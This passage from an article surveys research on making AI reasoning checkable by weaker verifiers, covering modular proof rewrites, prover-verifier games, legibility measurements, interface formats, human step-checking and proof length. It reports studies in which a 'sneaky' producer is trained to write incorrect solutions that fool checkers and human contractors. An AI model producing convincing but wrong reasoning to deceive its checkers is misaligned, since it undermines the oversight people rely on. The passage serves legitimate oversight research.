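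### Where the improvement came from

Barkallah and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system and repeated the Hard2Verify test.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| One call per original step, with the whole solution visible | Fewer false alarms, but six runs needed to catch as many errors as one ordinary reading |
| One call per original step, with only that step and the problem visible | Worse on both counts than with the whole solution visible |
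| Modules, with one call checking all of them | Better than an ordinary reading, worse than the full system |
| Modules checked separately, without the calibrator's own judgment | Worse than an ordinary reading |

The first two rows show that splitting up the checking isn't enough. A checker who sees one step in isolation can't see its premises. Hard2Verify also counts a step as an error if it relies on an earlier mistake, which that checker can't detect, so part of the poor result comes from the labelling rule.

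The rewrite helped even when a single model call covered the whole proof, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from stating the premises clearly. The modules were hardly smaller than the original steps, averaging 9.9 per solution against 9.3 steps. The model that rewrote the proofs also had instructions not to add missing arguments. The study is therefore better evidence for restating context than for making steps smaller.

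The calibrator reads the whole original solution and regrades every step, so the system still relies on a component that can follow the whole argument. However, the same model did the rewriting and the checking, so restating premises apparently didn't require a writer more competent than the checker, whereas filling a gap with a new idea would.

A rewrite can also change the argument. In this system, another call compared each module with the original and sent back any that strengthened a claim, dropped an argument or repaired a mistake. The results were slightly worse without this comparison.

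### Training producers to write for weaker checkers

Developers can also train the producer to write checkable arguments. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game between a powerful producer and a weak but trusted checker. The checker earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the producer earns one whenever the checker answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no".

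In one task, the checker had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The producer learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the checker learned to look there, so it didn't have to search the image. If the image had no plus sign, the producer sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the checker answered "no".

The order of play mattered. If the producer commits to a strategy first, the checker can exploit any information in the producer's messages, so the producer does best by revealing nothing. If the checker commits first, it can choose a rule that only true claims can satisfy, and the producer does best by supplying the evidence. Checkers trained alongside fully cooperative producers were easy to deceive.

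Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using grade-school maths problems with known answers. They first trained a producer only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and often worked through a problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

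The researchers then trained producers and checkers in alternating rounds:

1. They trained a small checker to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, including solutions from producers in earlier rounds.
2. They trained the producer in two roles. As a "helpful" producer, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the checker. As a "sneaky" one, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the checker.

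Over the rounds, the helpful producer solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as before training, and far more were correct. The sneaky producer's mistakes became subtler, and the contractors got worse at spotting them, although Kirchner and colleagues say this comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws.

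The checker's size also mattered. Training went well when the checker's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the producer's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the checker was as large as the producer, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because a producer can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker its own size. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes.

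The contractors could presumably have solved grade-school problems themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people can check reasoning they couldn't have produced. It does show that training against a small model can make reasoning quicker for people to check.

### The cost in accuracy

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' helpful producer reached about 60% accuracy, while the one trained only for correct answers reached about 80%. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution for a small checker without changing the answer.

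On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A producer that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time. That may be partly because this producer had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, so it could replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument. Labels for the translated steps would then give no information about the original steps, as with a formal proof that takes a different route.

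Without such training, a model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how useful its reasoning will be to a weaker model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They showed two small models longer and longer portions of correct solutions and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. The more accurate of the 12 models tended to help slightly less (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate, gpt-oss-120B, ranked 11th in how much it helped. Kimi K2 Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, helped the most, and its solutions were much longer and more repetitive. Finishing a solution is a different task from checking one, but this measure did help predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic.

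Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed a small Qwen model through training on 40 tasks. They tested whether a stronger model gave the same answer when it saw only the written reasoning as when it also saw the question. On 17 of the tasks, the reasoning became less sufficient by this test. In a task about rearranging matrices, for example, the answers could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. An extra reward for complete reasoning solved the problem without reducing accuracy. This shows that training can restore the missing steps, but it does not show that a weak checker could follow them.

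### Showing the same steps in a different format

A different format may help people check an argument even if nobody rewrites it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to grade-school problems in one of four formats. Each student judged ten solutions and tried to identify the wrong step in each faulty one.

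| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph linking each number to its source | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine in ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have judged 90% of them correctly. The last column is therefore better evidence. All three interactive formats were clearly better than plain text at helping students find the wrong step.

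The graph shows where each number comes from, much as a module lists its premises. But undergraduates already know grade-school maths. Like the experiment with contractors, the study shows that a clearer format can help people use the skills they have, but not whether it can replace missing ones.

### Judges who each saw one step

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then estimated how likely each step was to be valid, and the claim failed if any of its steps failed.

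Ought chose the settings that worked best after seeing the results. With those settings, the judges accepted 1 of 25 false claims but only 10 of 24 true ones. With another reasonable setting, they accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Different judges often gave very different estimates for the same step.

In eight of those nine false acceptances, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Four smaller claims seemed to support this, but none showed that the reviewer wanted people to see the political statement rather than the film's artistic side. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and no short quotation could show that the evidence was missing.

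Mistakes by the people who wrote the steps also contributed to 8 of the 12 false rejections. Ought thought many steps were still too complex and proposed splitting them further, but hadn't yet tried it. The experiment suggests that a weak checker depends heavily on whoever does the splitting. If the writer leaves out a necessary claim, splitting the remaining steps further doesn't restore it.

### How many checks to ask for

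Each additional check reduces the risk of accepting a false claim but increases the risk of rejecting a true one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyse this trade-off in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), in the case of a person who questions a language model about a claim and accepts it only if enough checks pass.

Suppose that, regardless of earlier results, each check passes a false claim at most half the time and a true claim 98% of the time. A false claim then passes five checks at most 3% of the time, and a true one passes 90% of the time. A reviewer who wants at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections needs exactly five checks, because four could accept 6% of false claims and six would reject 11% of true ones.

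Some tasks come with such a guarantee. To check whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a reader can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong, the comparison reveals the error at least half the time. In an example with assumed figures for human effort and reliability, Zhang and colleagues show that five such checks can meet both targets, while multiplying the matrices with the same total effort can't.

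Splitting a written proof into steps provides no such guarantee. If a long proof has one false step, checking one step at random will usually miss it, as with the 1,000 claims about the factors of N.

### When the small steps become too many

Splitting steps usually makes an argument several times longer. Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared compressed files of mathematical texts with their formal versions and found that the formal ones were about four times as long. Alpöge's formal proof has roughly 280 lines of code for each page of the reported prose version.

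In the worst case, though, the small steps would never fit in the universe. The logician George Boolos gave an example in 1987 in *A Curious Inference*. It has five premises about positive whole numbers, of which the first three define a function f and the last two describe some property D:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
- 1 has D.
- If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

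The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This is easy to believe, because the last two premises pass D from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on to every whole number. But a proof that goes one number at a time needs a step for every number up to f(5, 5). Although f(1, x) is only 2x and f(2, x) is 2ˣ, f(3, 5) already has nearly 20,000 digits, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

First-order logic allows statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the shortest proof in a basic version of this logic takes on the order of f(5, 5) steps. Proving and reusing first-order lemmas wouldn't help, because the lemma that would shorten the proof is about all properties of numbers.

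Boolos also gave a short proof in second-order logic, which does allow such statements. It uses the set of numbers that have every property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. Applying f to numbers in this set always gives a number in the set. D is one of those properties, so f(5, 5) has it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, found that automated theorem provers could discover a short proof and the lemmas it needed once people had supplied suitable abbreviations.

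Smaller steps can't help a checker who understands only the first-order language, because there would be too many to write down. That checker has to learn to reason about all properties at once, much as a reader of Bombelli's identity has to learn the rules for √−1.
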